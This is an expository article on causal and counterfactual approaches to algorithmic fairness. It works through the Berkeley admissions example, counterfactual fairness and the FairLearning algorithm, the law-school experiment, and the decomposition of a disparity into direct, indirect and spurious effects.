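# Causal and Counterfactual Methods for Measuring and Reducing Bias in Machine-Learning Models

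## Bias, causal graphs and counterfactuals

Analysts use causal and counterfactual methods for bias in machine learning to work out how a characteristic such as race or sex affects a trained model's output, and to change the model where that influence is improper. They begin with an explicit account of how the characteristic shapes the other facts on a person's record, such as income, address or test scores. They can then calculate what the record would have looked like had the person belonged to another group, and check what the model would have done with it. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced this reasoning to the study of fair prediction, using mathematics from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

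A protected attribute, A, is a characteristic on which a model's output should not improperly depend. Law or ethics determines which attributes deserve protection, and the mathematics takes that choice as given. Most of the literature codes A as 0 or 1 for simplicity. A predictor, Ŷ, is the trained model's output for a person. To train the model, a developer collects past records, each with some features X and an outcome Y, and fits a function that predicts Y from X. For a lender, Y might be whether a borrower repaid and Ŷ the lender's forecast of repayment.

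The distinction between Y and Ŷ matters because Y can itself be biased. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a city that predicts crime from arrest records. A resident with Y = 0 may have broken the law without being caught, and neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests as a result. A predictor that matched Y perfectly would therefore reproduce the pattern of policing.

### Three criteria that use no causal model

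The simplest proposal is to leave the attribute A out of the predictor's inputs, so that Ŷ = f(X). Such a predictor satisfies *unawareness*. But other features often carry the same information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these features redundant encodings. A home address is one example. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, note that it often predicts race with fairly high accuracy. If a lender removes race from the inputs but keeps address, the predictor may still have much of the same information.

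*Demographic parity* looks at outputs instead of inputs. It requires the same rate of favourable predictions in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could approve sound borrowers in one group and choose borrowers carelessly in the other, and still pass as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. This can happen without malice when the lender has little data on one group. Second, parity can rule out decisions based on a perfect forecast. If 80 of every 100 people in one group would repay and 60 of every 100 in the other, a lender who approved exactly those people would fail the test.

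Their own proposal, *equality of opportunity*, compares only people whose outcome is the favourable one:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

With the same figures, a lender who approves 72 of the 80 good borrowers in one group (90%) must approve 54 of the 60 in the other. The perfect forecast now meets the criterion. But the criterion places no requirement on how the lender treats people who would default, and it treats Y as correct. If Y is an arrest record, equal rates among people with the same record do not address how they got that record.

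### One gap, several possible causes

An analyst can check demographic parity and equality of opportunity from a table of groups, outcomes and predictions. Such a table may show a gap between groups without showing its cause.

The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Loftus and colleagues recount that in autumn 1973 the university admitted about 44.3% of the men and 34.6% of the women who applied. Departments made the decisions, and each admitted men and women at roughly the same rate, but a larger share of the women than of the men had applied to the most selective departments.

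Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, turn the story into two small models that both produce a gap of 14 percentage points between men's and women's admission rates. In both, half the applicants are men, and 70% of men but only 50% of women apply to the sciences, while the rest apply to the arts and humanities. In the "department model", the chance of admission is 0.1 for the arts and 0.8 for the sciences, whatever the applicant's sex. The admission rate is therefore 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 59% for men and 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 45% for women. In the "direct model", department has no effect and being a man adds 0.14 to the chance of admission.

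Plečko and Bareinboim start their direct model from a base chance of 0.1, which gives overall rates of 24% and 10%. Raising the base to 0.45 makes the overall rates agree as well:

| | Department model | Direct model, base 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Men admitted, overall | 59% | 59% |
| Women admitted, overall | 45% | 45% |
| Men and women admitted, sciences | 80% and 80% | 59% and 45% |
| Men and women admitted, arts | 10% and 10% | 59% and 45% |

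The right correction depends on which model is true. Under the direct model, the university can remove the gap by no longer using sex in its admissions decisions. Under the department model, it never used sex, so that reform would change nothing. A remedy would instead have to address how applicants choose departments or how much that choice affects their chance of admission.

The lower rows of the table distinguish these two models, but more detailed data will not always be enough to tell models apart. Hardt and colleagues construct two lending scenarios, with A and Y each coded as −1 or 1, in which even the detailed figures match. In the first, group membership affects repayment, and the lender also sees a measure of financial activity, X₂, that reflects whether the person will repay. Knowing the group shifts the log-odds of repayment by 2A, and knowing the financial activity shifts them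 by a further 2X₂. The best possible score is therefore A + X₂, which raises or lowers people's scores according to their group. In the second, group membership affects income, X₃, and income alone determines repayment, with log-odds of 2X₃, so the best possible score is income.

Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of income to match the distribution of A + X₂ within each group. Group, outcome and best score then have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so a test that uses only those three quantities cannot distinguish a score that profiles people by group from one that uses their income. Adding the features to the data does not help unless someone also specifies what those features mean or what causes what.

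*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) uses the same pair to prove that no criterion computed from the joint distribution alone can always determine whether A influences the best predictor by a route that nobody has accepted as legitimate. The proof depends on a numerical coincidence. Assuming faithfulness, which rules out such coincidences, would make it possible to tell the two structures apart from data. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that predictors produce these coincidences naturally. That seems right for the lending example, because once the best possible score is known, group membership adds no information about the outcome, whatever the underlying causes.

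### Causal graphs and structural causal models

The tables do not show what causes what. A *causal graph* adds this information in a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops. A variable's *parents*, or direct causes, are the variables with arrows pointing straight into it. Its *descendants* are all the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forward.

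The admissions graph has three variables: sex (A), department (D) and the decision, treated here as the output Ŷ. Arrows run from A to D, from D to Ŷ, and directly from A to Ŷ. Department is a descendant of sex. It is also a *mediator*, because it lies on a causal path from the protected attribute to the output.

Plečko and Bareinboim point out that the strong assumptions in a causal graph are the missing arrows. An arrow from A to Ŷ means that sex may affect the decision directly, though the effect could be zero. Leaving the arrow out assumes that there is no direct effect. For a trained model, the arrows into the predictor are easy to determine. Kilbertus and colleagues draw the predictor as a variable whose parents are its inputs, which a developer can list. It is less certain which arrows belong between the facts of people's lives.

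A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, and a *hidden confounder* is one that nobody measured. If unrecorded family circumstances affected both the choice of department and the strength of an application, they would be a hidden confounder of department and decision.

A graph leaves open how strong each influence is and what form it takes. A *structural causal model* adds that detail. It consists of the observed variables, a set of *background variables* U that stand for unobserved factors, a probability distribution over U, and one equation for each observed variable, which computes it from its parents and its background factors. Here are the equations that Plečko and Bareinboim use for the department model, with A = 1 for men, D = 1 for the sciences, and U_D and U_Y spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1:

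D = 1 if U_D < 0.5 + 0.2A, and otherwise 0

Ŷ = 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + 0.7D, and otherwise 0.

U_D stands for an applicant's inclination towards or away from science, and U_Y for the impression they made at interview (a low value means a good impression). The values of A, U_D and U_Y determine everything else about the applicant in the model. All the randomness comes from the background variables, so we can ask about one person instead of a group.

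### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Causal questions come at three levels. An *association* is a pattern in the observed data, such as P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), the rate of admission among men. Pearl's example, in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), is that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. A shop can learn this from its receipts without knowing why it is true.

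An *intervention*, written do(A = a), sets a variable A to a chosen value a and leaves every other equation unchanged. It deletes the arrows into A in the graph and replaces the equation for A with the constant a in the model. Its average effect is the mean difference it makes across the whole population.

Loftus and colleagues show with three linear equations how far this can differ from an association. Suppose that family wealth Z affects both hours of exam coaching C and exam score S:

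Z = U_Z,  C = Z + U_C,  S = C + Z + U_S,

where the background variables are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. (The coaching story and the coefficients of 1 are for illustration; theirs are general.) Setting coaching to c by intervention gives an average score of c, so each extra unit of coaching raises the score by 1. Among students who happen to have had c units, however, the average score is 1.5c, because students with more coaching also tend to be wealthier. Half a point of every 1.5 is due to wealth. In the admissions model nothing causes sex, so the association and the average effect coincide at 14 points. That is not always so for protected attributes. In Plečko and Bareinboim's graph of criminal-risk data from Florida, race is associated with age without being a cause of it, and some of the racial gap in risk scores may reflect age.

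A *counterfactual* is what the output would have been for a particular person if A had been different, given everything known about her. According to *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), each step from association to intervention to counterfactual requires strictly stronger assumptions or data, and the last step requires a fully specified model.

### The three steps of a counterfactual

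The calculation has three steps, known as abduction, action and prediction. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, illustrate them with a tax authority that uses a classifier to estimate the probability of fraud, a scenario they base on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Nationality N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants. Income I, on a scale from 0 to 1, follows the equation

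I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U.

Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, and the classifier assigns him a 0.2 probability of fraud. Would it have assigned the same probability if he had been an immigrant?

1. **Abduction** uses the facts about Bob to recover his background variable. Since 0.9 = 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + U, his U is 0.2.
2. **Action** sets his nationality to immigrant, N = 0, and leaves the income equation alone.
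3. **Prediction** recomputes the rest with Bob's own U. His income would have been 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

(The worked steps in the paper misprint the action as N = 1. Its answer of 0.7 is correct.)

The auditor next gives the classifier an immigrant with an income of 0.7 and compares the result with 0.2. Counterfactual fairness is based on this comparison. It requires that a person's prediction have the same distribution had their protected attribute been different. Unawareness, which means withholding the protected attribute from the classifier, does not guarantee this. If the classifier never saw nationality and flagged every income below 0.8, it would still flag Bob as an immigrant but not as a local.

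The accuracy of this answer depends on the equation. If being local added 0.4 to income instead of 0.2, Bob's U would be 0 and his income as an immigrant would be 0.5. If nationality had no effect on income, his income would stay at 0.9.

This use of "counterfactual" differs from its use in *counterfactual explanations*, which describe what a person could change, such as a debt or savings balance, to get a different decision.

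Bob's record fixes U exactly, which is unusual. More often a record only narrows U down, and abduction then yields a probability distribution over the background variables, which is the version Kusner and colleagues use. Take a woman in the department model who applied to the arts and was rejected. Her choice shows that U_D was at least 0.5, and her rejection shows that U_Y was at least 0.1. As a man she would have applied to the sciences if U_D was below 0.7, which has probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The sciences would have admitted her if U_Y was below 0.8, which has probability 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The arts would have rejected her again. Her chance of admission as a man is therefore about 31%. The rate for men in general is 59%, but most of those men have background values that her record rules out.

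### What data can and cannot determine

A causal quantity is *identifiable* if an analyst can compute it from the distribution of the observed data, given the causal assumptions. Under Pearl's formal definition, which *On the Definition of Identifiability* restates, this means that any two models with the same graph and the same observed distribution must give the same value for the quantity. If two such models give different values, more data of the same kind will not show which value is correct.

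In the coaching example, the effect of coaching is identifiable when the data include wealth. The analyst compares students of equal wealth, finds that each unit of coaching goes with one extra point, and averages over the levels of wealth. If wealth is hidden, the analyst sees only the slope of 1.5, which could come from a true effect of 1 plus confounding by wealth, or from a true effect of 1.5 with no confounding. Many fairness analyses assume there is no hidden confounding. Plečko and Bareinboim offer a template graph that sorts variables into the protected attribute, confounders, mediators and outcome, and its basic form allows no hidden confounding between those groups. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) starts from the same template and assumption.

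Counterfactuals about individuals can fail the test even when there is no hidden confounder and everybody agrees on the graph. For example, we can change the department model so that men apply to the sciences when U_D is above 0.3, while women still apply to them when U_D is below 0.5. Men still choose the sciences 70% of the time, and every observed rate and the average result of every intervention stay the same. But had the rejected woman, whose U_D is at least 0.5, been a man, she would now certainly have applied to the sciences, and her chance of admission would be 78% instead of 31%.

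Neither surveys nor experiments could show which rule is true, since nobody observes the same applicant as both a woman and a man. Loftus and colleagues conclude more generally that structural equations with unobserved inputs can be tested only under further assumptions that are themselves untestable. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a related result, the causal hierarchy theorem, that observational data alone are almost never enough to recover counterfactual distributions. Analysts usually supply the missing information by drawing the graph from knowledge of the subject, or inferring part of it from data by causal discovery, and then assuming a form for the equations.

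## Counterfactual fairness and how to train a predictor that meets it

The tax example compared Bob's fraud probability with the one he would have received if he had been an immigrant. Kusner and colleagues turned this comparison into a formal requirement on predictors, wrote an algorithm for training a predictor that meets it, and tried the algorithm on the records of American law students. Much of the later work on causal fairness starts from their paper, including work that disagrees with parts of it.

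### The definition, term by term

A predictor Ŷ is *counterfactually fair* if, for every record X = x and A = a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every other value a′ that the protected attribute can take.

On both sides, the terms to the right of the bar are the person's actual record, including her actual group. They are the evidence for abduction, so both sides use the same probability distribution over her background variables U.

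The two sides differ only in the subscript. On the left, Ŷ_{A←a}(U) is the output after setting A to the value it already has. This changes nothing, so the left side describes the prediction the person actually receives. On the right, Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) is the output after setting A to a′ and recomputing the person's features, and then the prediction, with the same U. For Bob, both sides would have to put all their probability on 0.2.

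In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Ricardo Silva (2024), who co-wrote the definition, defends it against the claim that it is equivalent to demographic parity. He also explains why the definition conditions on both A and X. He and his co-authors wanted to make explicit that a fair predictor may use the protected attribute and its descendants as evidence about U. He considers it a mistake to forbid the use of the protected attribute, as unawareness does.

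Plečko and Bareinboim object that the definition does not fully apply to individuals, because it compares two distributions and does not require the same U to give the same output in both worlds. A predictor that added fresh random noise in each world could satisfy it even though the two outputs almost never matched. Kusner and colleagues discuss a stricter version in their supplement, which requires the two outputs to be equal with probability 1. Silva thinks the cases where the two versions differ are useless in practice. He is right that the choice doesn't matter for an ordinary trained model that computes f(x, a) with no added noise, because the two versions are then equivalent. The left side of the definition puts all its probability on a single number, so the right side must too.

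Counterfactual fairness restricts which information may influence a prediction but doesn't require the prediction to be accurate, so deciding every prediction by coin toss would satisfy it.

### Why an average effect is not enough

A weaker requirement would be that an intervention on A has no effect on average:

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a′)).

This is easier to check, because it does not involve two outcomes for the same person. But it allows a predictor to favour half the population and harm the other half. Loftus and colleagues give an extreme case, in which U is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the output depends on A and U as follows:

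| | Output if A = 0 | Output if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| People with U = 0 (half) | 1 | 0 |
| People with U = 1 (half) | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average effect of A is zero, yet every single person would have received the opposite prediction in the other group.

Comparing people with the same features does not show whether a predictor is counterfactually fair. Suppose that a test score is X = A + U, so that members of group 1 get an extra point, and that the predictor outputs U. Changing a person's group would not change their prediction, so the predictor is counterfactually fair. But among people who score 5, those in group 1 have a U of 4 and those in group 0 have a U of 5, so their predictions differ. This difference arises because the comparison is between different people who happen to have the same score, not because A affects the prediction.

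### Predictors built from non-descendants

The simplest way to meet the definition is to compute Ŷ only from variables that are neither A nor descendants of A. Kusner and colleagues prove that any such predictor is counterfactually fair.

To see why, take any such variable W. An equation computes W from its parents and background variables, other equations compute those parents, and so on back to the start of the graph. A cannot appear in this chain, since arrows would then lead from A to W. Replacing the equation for A with a constant therefore leaves W unchanged, so W_{A←a}(u) = W_{A←a′}(u) for every value u of the background variables. The same holds for any function of such variables. Since abduction gives each u the same probability on both sides of the definition, the two sides are equal.

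The background variables U have no parents, so they cannot be descendants of the protected attribute. Any function g(U) is therefore counterfactually fair, and the training algorithm relies on this.

The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. A predictor that uses descendants of A can still be counterfactually fair if the influence of A cancels out overall, though this influence generally does not cancel. Path-specific versions of the definition deliberately let A affect the prediction through some descendants, such as an applicant's choice of department.

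The lemma also allows some inputs that look wrong. If the applicant's race is protected but the mother's race is not, a predictor may use the mother's race, because it is a cause of the applicant's race, not an effect. Kusner and colleagues reply that the problem in such a case is the list of protected attributes, which should normally include the causes of any attribute on it. Silva has since stressed that this was advice to the analyst, not part of the definition.

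### The red car

Kusner and colleagues use an insurance example to show that leaving race out of the inputs is not always the safe choice, although the lemma might imply that it is.

An insurer wants to predict a driver's accident rate, Y. It knows the driver's race, A, and how strongly the driver prefers red cars, X. Aggressive driving, U, which nobody records, leads to more accidents and also to a taste for red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than others do, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. The arrows run from A to X, from U to X and from U to Y. In linear form, with A and U independent,

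X = αA + βU,  Y = γU.

Suppose that the insurer leaves race out and regresses Y on X alone. The slope is

λ = βγv_U / (α²v_A + β²v_U),

where v_U and v_A are the variances of U and A. Had a driver in group 0 belonged to group 1, her X would have been α higher and her predicted accident rate λα higher, although her driving would have been the same. With α = 2, β = γ = 1, v_U = 1 and two groups of equal size (so that v_A = 0.25), the slope is 0.5. Everyone in group 1 then has a predicted accident rate one full point higher than they would have had in group 0.

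Now suppose that the insurer regresses Y on both X and A. The coefficients are γ/β on X and −αγ/β on A, and the prediction is

(γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = (γ/β)(X − αA) = γU.

With the same numbers, this is X − 2A. The regression subtracts the part of a driver's colour preference that comes from race, and the remainder measures aggressiveness. Changing a driver's race changes X and 2A by the same amount, so the prediction stays the same.

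This repair works only because of the structure of the causal graph. If X affects the outcome, as when heavier policing of a neighbourhood produces more arrests, then Y = γU + θX. A regression on X and A will reproduce that equation, so changing a person's group will shift their prediction by αθ. Kusner and colleagues also consider a university that predicts its students' success after graduation. They suppose that discrimination affects careers directly, so that Y = γU + ηA and the prediction shifts by η. In both cases the regression fails to be counterfactually fair because it correctly predicts an outcome that A has influenced. A fair predictor would have to use U alone.

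### The FairLearning algorithm

Since U is not in the data, someone has to infer it. The algorithm that Kusner and colleagues propose, FairLearning, takes two inputs: a set of training records (a, x, y) and a causal model that includes the equations and the distribution of U. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) calls the availability of such a model a very strong assumption. Given the model, the algorithm runs as follows:

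1. For each person in the training data, draw m values of U from its distribution given that person's x and a. This is the abduction step. Where no formula exists, the algorithm uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard simulation method for sampling from complicated distributions.
2. Replace the person's record with m copies, and attach one of the sampled values of U to each.
3. Fit a predictor g, such as a regression or a neural network, whose only inputs are U and the observed non-descendants of A. The fitting minimises the error between g and the recorded outcome y over the enlarged data set.
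4. For a new person, infer the distribution of U from x and a, and report the average of g over that distribution.

The algorithm uses the protected attribute and its descendants only to infer U. A preference score of 3 implies a different level of aggressiveness in each racial group, so the algorithm needs the driver's group to interpret the score. It does not use the outcome Y to infer an individual's U, even in training, because a new applicant has no outcome yet.

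Kusner and colleagues present this as a way to learn from biased outcomes, because g does not take A or its descendants as inputs and so can reproduce only the part of Y that U and the non-descendants of A explain.

The lemma does not cover the last step of the algorithm. It applies to g, which takes U as its input, but the algorithm reports an average computed from the person's record. When the record leaves U uncertain, that average can violate the definition of counterfactual fairness.

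Suppose that department is the only feature in the department model from the admissions example, and that g returns U_D, where a higher value means less inclination towards science. A woman who applied to the arts has a U_D between 0.5 and 1, so the algorithm outputs the average, 0.75. If she had been a man, there is a 40% chance that she would have applied to the sciences, and the algorithm would have output 0.35, the average for men in the sciences. Otherwise it would have output 0.85, the average for men in the arts. Her score would have changed in either case. It would have stayed the same if her record determined U exactly, as in the red-car example.

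### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumptions. Each level is stronger than the one before and lets an analyst recover more of U, which gives the predictor more information.

At Level 1, the predictor uses only observed features that are not descendants of A. The analyst needs to know which variables A can affect but does not need any equations. She discards every feature that descends from A, and *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that this may be impractical if all of them do. This is often the case with race and sex, which are present from birth.

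At Level 2, the analyst assumes an unobserved cause, such as a student's knowledge, that is independent of A and influences the observed features with some randomness. The analyst then infers what they can about that cause from the features and uses it as the predictor's input.

It is hard to know whether the inferred variable is the intended one. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) criticises neural-network versions of this approach because the latent variable is not identifiable and may remain correlated with the protected attribute. A simpler model can have a similar problem. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) shows that if the fitted equations omit part of A's real effect on a feature, the latent variable can absorb it, and adds a training penalty that discourages dependence on A. Kusner and colleagues accept penalties of this kind as a way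 to fit the causal model but do not enforce one themselves.

At Level 3, the analyst assumes that each feature equals a function of its parents plus an error term. She can calculate the error exactly, by subtraction, and use it as an input to the predictor. Suppose that average college grades are 3.3 in one group and 3.0 in another. A student from the lower-scoring group with a 3.2 has an error of +0.2, while a student from the higher-scoring group with a 3.4 has an error of +0.1. A predictor that uses these errors ranks the first student higher. This ranking is right if group membership shifts everybody's grades by a fixed amount, but no data set can confirm that assumption because it concerns outcomes that can't be observed.

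Part of the assumption can be checked. Subtracting averages makes the errors uncorrelated with group membership but does not make them independent of it. If grades vary more widely in one group, a very large or very small error still indicates which group a student belongs to. Chakraborti, Patra and Noble (2019) warn in *Contrastive Fairness in Machine Learning* that predictions built on such errors may still depend on race and sex in non-linear ways.

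Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic raise a different objection. They imagine a disability that halves the time a person can spend studying. Someone who does well enough to apply to law school in spite of it is probably exceptional. But so are the other applicants with the disability, and a model that compared her with them would treat her as average. Silva replies that a causal model can include the assumption that the disability lowers scores. If two applicants have equal scores and only one has the disability, the model will then infer that without the disability she would have scored at least as well as the other applicant, and a sensible predictor will rank her at least as high.

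Silva's reply works if the model correctly estimates the size of the disadvantage. A model fitted only to people who applied could easily underestimate it, since the people the disability held back most never applied.

### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tested the method on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The data include each student's race, sex, law-school entrance exam score (LSAT), grade-point average before law school (GPA) and average grade in the first year of law school (FYA). The task is to predict FYA so that a school could use the prediction in admissions. Everyone in the data had already got into law school, so the concern about who applies is relevant here too.

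Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex affect the LSAT, the GPA and the FYA. That left no observed feature for a Level 1 predictor. For Level 2 they postulated a single latent variable, knowledge (K), with race R and sex S as the protected attributes:

GPA ~ Normal(b_G + w_G^R R + w_G^S S + w_G^K K, σ_G)

LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b_L + w_L^R R + w_L^S S + w_L^K K))

FYA ~ Normal(w_F^R R + w_F^S S + w_F^K K, 1)

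K ~ Normal(0, 1).

Each w is a weight estimated from the data, and each b is a constant. Knowledge, race and sex influence each of the three grades, but knowledge is independent of race and sex. Kusner and colleagues used the statistical program Stan to infer each student's knowledge, K, and trained a predictor called Fair K on it.

The Level 3 model has no knowledge variable. It gives each grade its own error term:

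GPA = b_G + w_G^R R + w_G^S S + ε_G

LSAT = b_L + w_L^R R + w_L^S S + ε_L

FYA = b_F + w_F^R R + w_F^S S + ε_F.

The errors are independent of race and sex but may be correlated with one another, and that correlation makes prediction possible. Kusner and colleagues regressed GPA and LSAT on race and sex, kept the residuals as estimates of ε_G and ε_L, and used them to predict FYA. They call this predictor Fair Add.

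They trained on 80% of the students and measured the root-mean-square error (RMSE) on the rest. RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual grades, so lower is better.

| Predictor | Inputs | RMSE | Increase over full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 | – |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 | 2.4% |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 | 5.2% |
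| Fair K (Level 2) | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 | 6.4% |

As expected, both fair predictors are less accurate than the unfair ones, and the stronger assumptions of Level 3 recover some of the lost accuracy. Kusner and colleagues describe this loss as small, but that is hard to judge from these figures. They do not include the error of a predictor that gives everybody the average grade, so we cannot tell how much of the useful information in GPA and LSAT the fair predictors kept.

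Later work makes it possible to say how much of the loss is unavoidable. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, assume that A is independent of U and that a person's record determines U exactly. They prove that perfect counterfactual fairness must then raise the mean squared error of the best possible predictor by at least

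σ_A² · E_U[(E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])²],

where σ_A² is the variance of A. The cost depends on how much the outcome differs between groups among people with the same U. In the red-car example it is zero, because race has no effect on accidents. In the example of graduates' careers it is η²σ_A², or a quarter of η² when the groups are of equal size.

The Level 3 law-school model meets both assumptions. If its equations are correct and the errors are linearly related, no predictor can be more accurate than Fair Add without giving up some fairness.

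Fair K seems to lose more accuracy than it needs to. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) repeated the Level 2 analysis for Black and White students in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. In their version of counterfactual fairness, a student's counterfactual record keeps the same latent ability but has new random noise. Fair K had 1.086 times the error of an unconstrained predictor. Their method, which adjusts an existing predictor's outputs so that they have the same distribution in both groups at each level of ability, had 1.054 times the error. It was slightly less fair, with 0.9% of the unconstrained predictor's unfairness remaining, against 0.15% for Fair K.

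Kusner and colleagues also tested whether the full and unaware predictors were counterfactually fair. Nobody can observe a student's grades as a member of another race, so they assumed the Level 2 model was true and fitted it to the real data. They used the fitted model to generate two versions of each artificial student, one with the original race and sex and one with either race or sex changed. They then compared the distributions of predicted grades for the two versions.

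The full predictor's distribution shifted with every tested change of race, and the unaware predictor's shifted less. Neither moved much with a change of sex, because the fitted model gave sex little influence on grades. The model's weights for GPA were 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, and its weights for LSAT were 1.1 for both.

If the assumed model is true, a shift in these distributions shows that a predictor is unfair. Even then, matching distributions do not show that the predictor is fair to each student, because individual students can move up and down within the distributions without changing them. Average effects have the same weakness, which the definition was meant to avoid.

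Kusner and colleagues anticipate the objection that a test built on their own assumptions was bound to favour their method. They reply that researchers usually assess causal methods on simulated data that fit the method's assumptions, and that checking the causal model is a separate task with its own literature. This is a fair defence if the experiment is meant only to show how the algorithm behaves on a finite sample. But the experiment gives no evidence that a single quantity called knowledge influences all three grades, or that this quantity is independent of race. Fair K's fairness to real applicants depends on both assumptions.

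## Splitting a disparity by causal route

Counterfactual fairness counts every effect of the protected attribute against a predictor, by any causal route. This is often stricter than people want. A predictor that reproduced the decisions in the Berkeley department model, where sex matters only through the choice of department, would violate counterfactual fairness, because some women would have applied to a different department had they been men. Many people would still say that a university may turn away more applicants from a crowded department, and that it discriminates only if it treats men and women differently within a department. They object to the direct arrow from sex to admission but accept the route through department.

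Counterfactual fairness can also be too lenient, because effects along different routes can cancel. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company that pays people according to their performance. Women perform one unit better than men on average, but a biased executive adds one unit to every man's salary. If a woman had been a man, she would have performed one unit worse but received the extra unit, so her salary would have been the same. The salaries are therefore counterfactually fair, even though a man earns more than a woman who performs equally well.

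### Testing the Berkeley data for a direct effect

In 1975, Peter Bickel and his colleagues published the Berkeley figures and concluded that the committees showed no pattern of discrimination, since men and women had similar admission rates within departments. The statistician William Kruskal objected that comparing men and women within departments can mislead if something unrecorded affects both which department people apply to and whether they are admitted. For example, if only the most skilled women apply to engineering while men of all abilities do, a department that admits men and women at the same rate is holding women to a higher standard.

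Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, tested for a direct effect while allowing for hidden causes of this kind. They assume that no hidden factor links sex itself to department or decision. If sex has no direct effect on admission, the data must then satisfy the following inequality for every department d, and the same inequality with the sexes exchanged:

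P(applies to d and is admitted | woman) + P(applies to d and is rejected | man) ≤ 1.

To see why, suppose that department d would admit 60% of applicants if everybody applied there. Without a direct effect, a person's background variables determine whether d would admit them, and these variables have the same distribution among women and men. At most 60% of women can therefore apply to d and get in, and at most 40% of men can apply to d and be turned away, so the two shares cannot add up to more than 100%. Pearl derived these conditions, called the instrumental-variable inequalities, in 1995.

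Bhadane and colleagues applied the inequalities to the six largest departments. They drew a million sets of population proportions that were plausible given the data, and every set satisfied the inequalities. They also proved that whenever the inequalities hold, some model without a direct effect fits the data. A model with a direct effect may fit too, so they called the fairness of the admissions "undecidable".

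The result is little evidence that the university did not discriminate, because these data could hardly have failed the test. The two shares can add up to more than 100% only if a department attracts more than half of the men or more than half of the women, and none of the six attracted more than a third of either. The inequalities would have held even if the committees had admitted every man and rejected every woman. Only a bizarre hidden cause could explain such decisions without discrimination, but the test's assumptions do not exclude one. A more informative analysis has to limit the strength of the hidden cause, as sensitivity analysis does.

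### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

An analyst who assumes there is no hidden confounding can measure how much of a gap comes through each route. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2017) gives the definitions. A = 1 is the disadvantaged group, and A = 0 is the other group, used as the baseline. W is the set of mediators, and Z is the set of confounders, which are associated with A but not caused by it, as age is associated with race in the Florida data.

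The definitions use a *nested counterfactual*, which is one counterfactual inside another. Ŷ_{1,W_0} is the output a person would receive if A were 1 along the direct arrow but the mediators W kept the values they would have had under A = 0. Pearl's version for Berkeley is an experiment in which women keep their choice of department but write "male" on the application form. The ordinary counterfactual Ŷ_0 sets A to 0 along every route.

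The *direct effect* of moving from 0 to 1, among people whose actual group is a, is

DE_{0,1}(y | a) = P(Ŷ_{1,W_0} = y | A = a) − P(Ŷ_0 = y | A = a).

The *indirect effect* leaves the direct arrow at 0 and changes the mediators:

IE_{0,1}(y | a) = P(Ŷ_{0,W_1} = y | A = a) − P(Ŷ_0 = y | A = a).

The *spurious effect* gives everyone the value A = 0 and compares the people who are actually in the two groups:

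SE_{0,1}(y) = P(Ŷ_0 = y | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = y | A = 0).

Any difference that remains must come from ways in which the groups differ that A did not cause. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the observed gap is

P(Ŷ = y | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = y | A = 0) = SE_{0,1}(y) + IE_{0,1}(y | 1) − DE_{1,0}(y | 1).

This is the *causal explanation formula*. It holds for any equations and any distribution of the background variables, and for average outputs as well as probabilities. The direct effect has a minus sign because its indices are reversed. It measures how much members of group 1 would gain if the direct arrow carried the value for group 0 instead.

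A linear example shows how the terms fit together. Let

Ŷ = −2A + 3W + Z,  W = −A + U,

where U has mean 0 in both groups. Let the mean of Z be 10 in group 0 and 8.5 in group 1, a difference of −1.5. We can get from the average output of group 0 to that of group 1 in three steps:

| People | A on the direct arrow | A used to compute W | Average Ŷ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | – |
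| Group 1 | 0 | 0 | 8.5 | −1.5 (spurious) |
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 5.5 | −3 (indirect) |
| Group 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | −2 (direct) |

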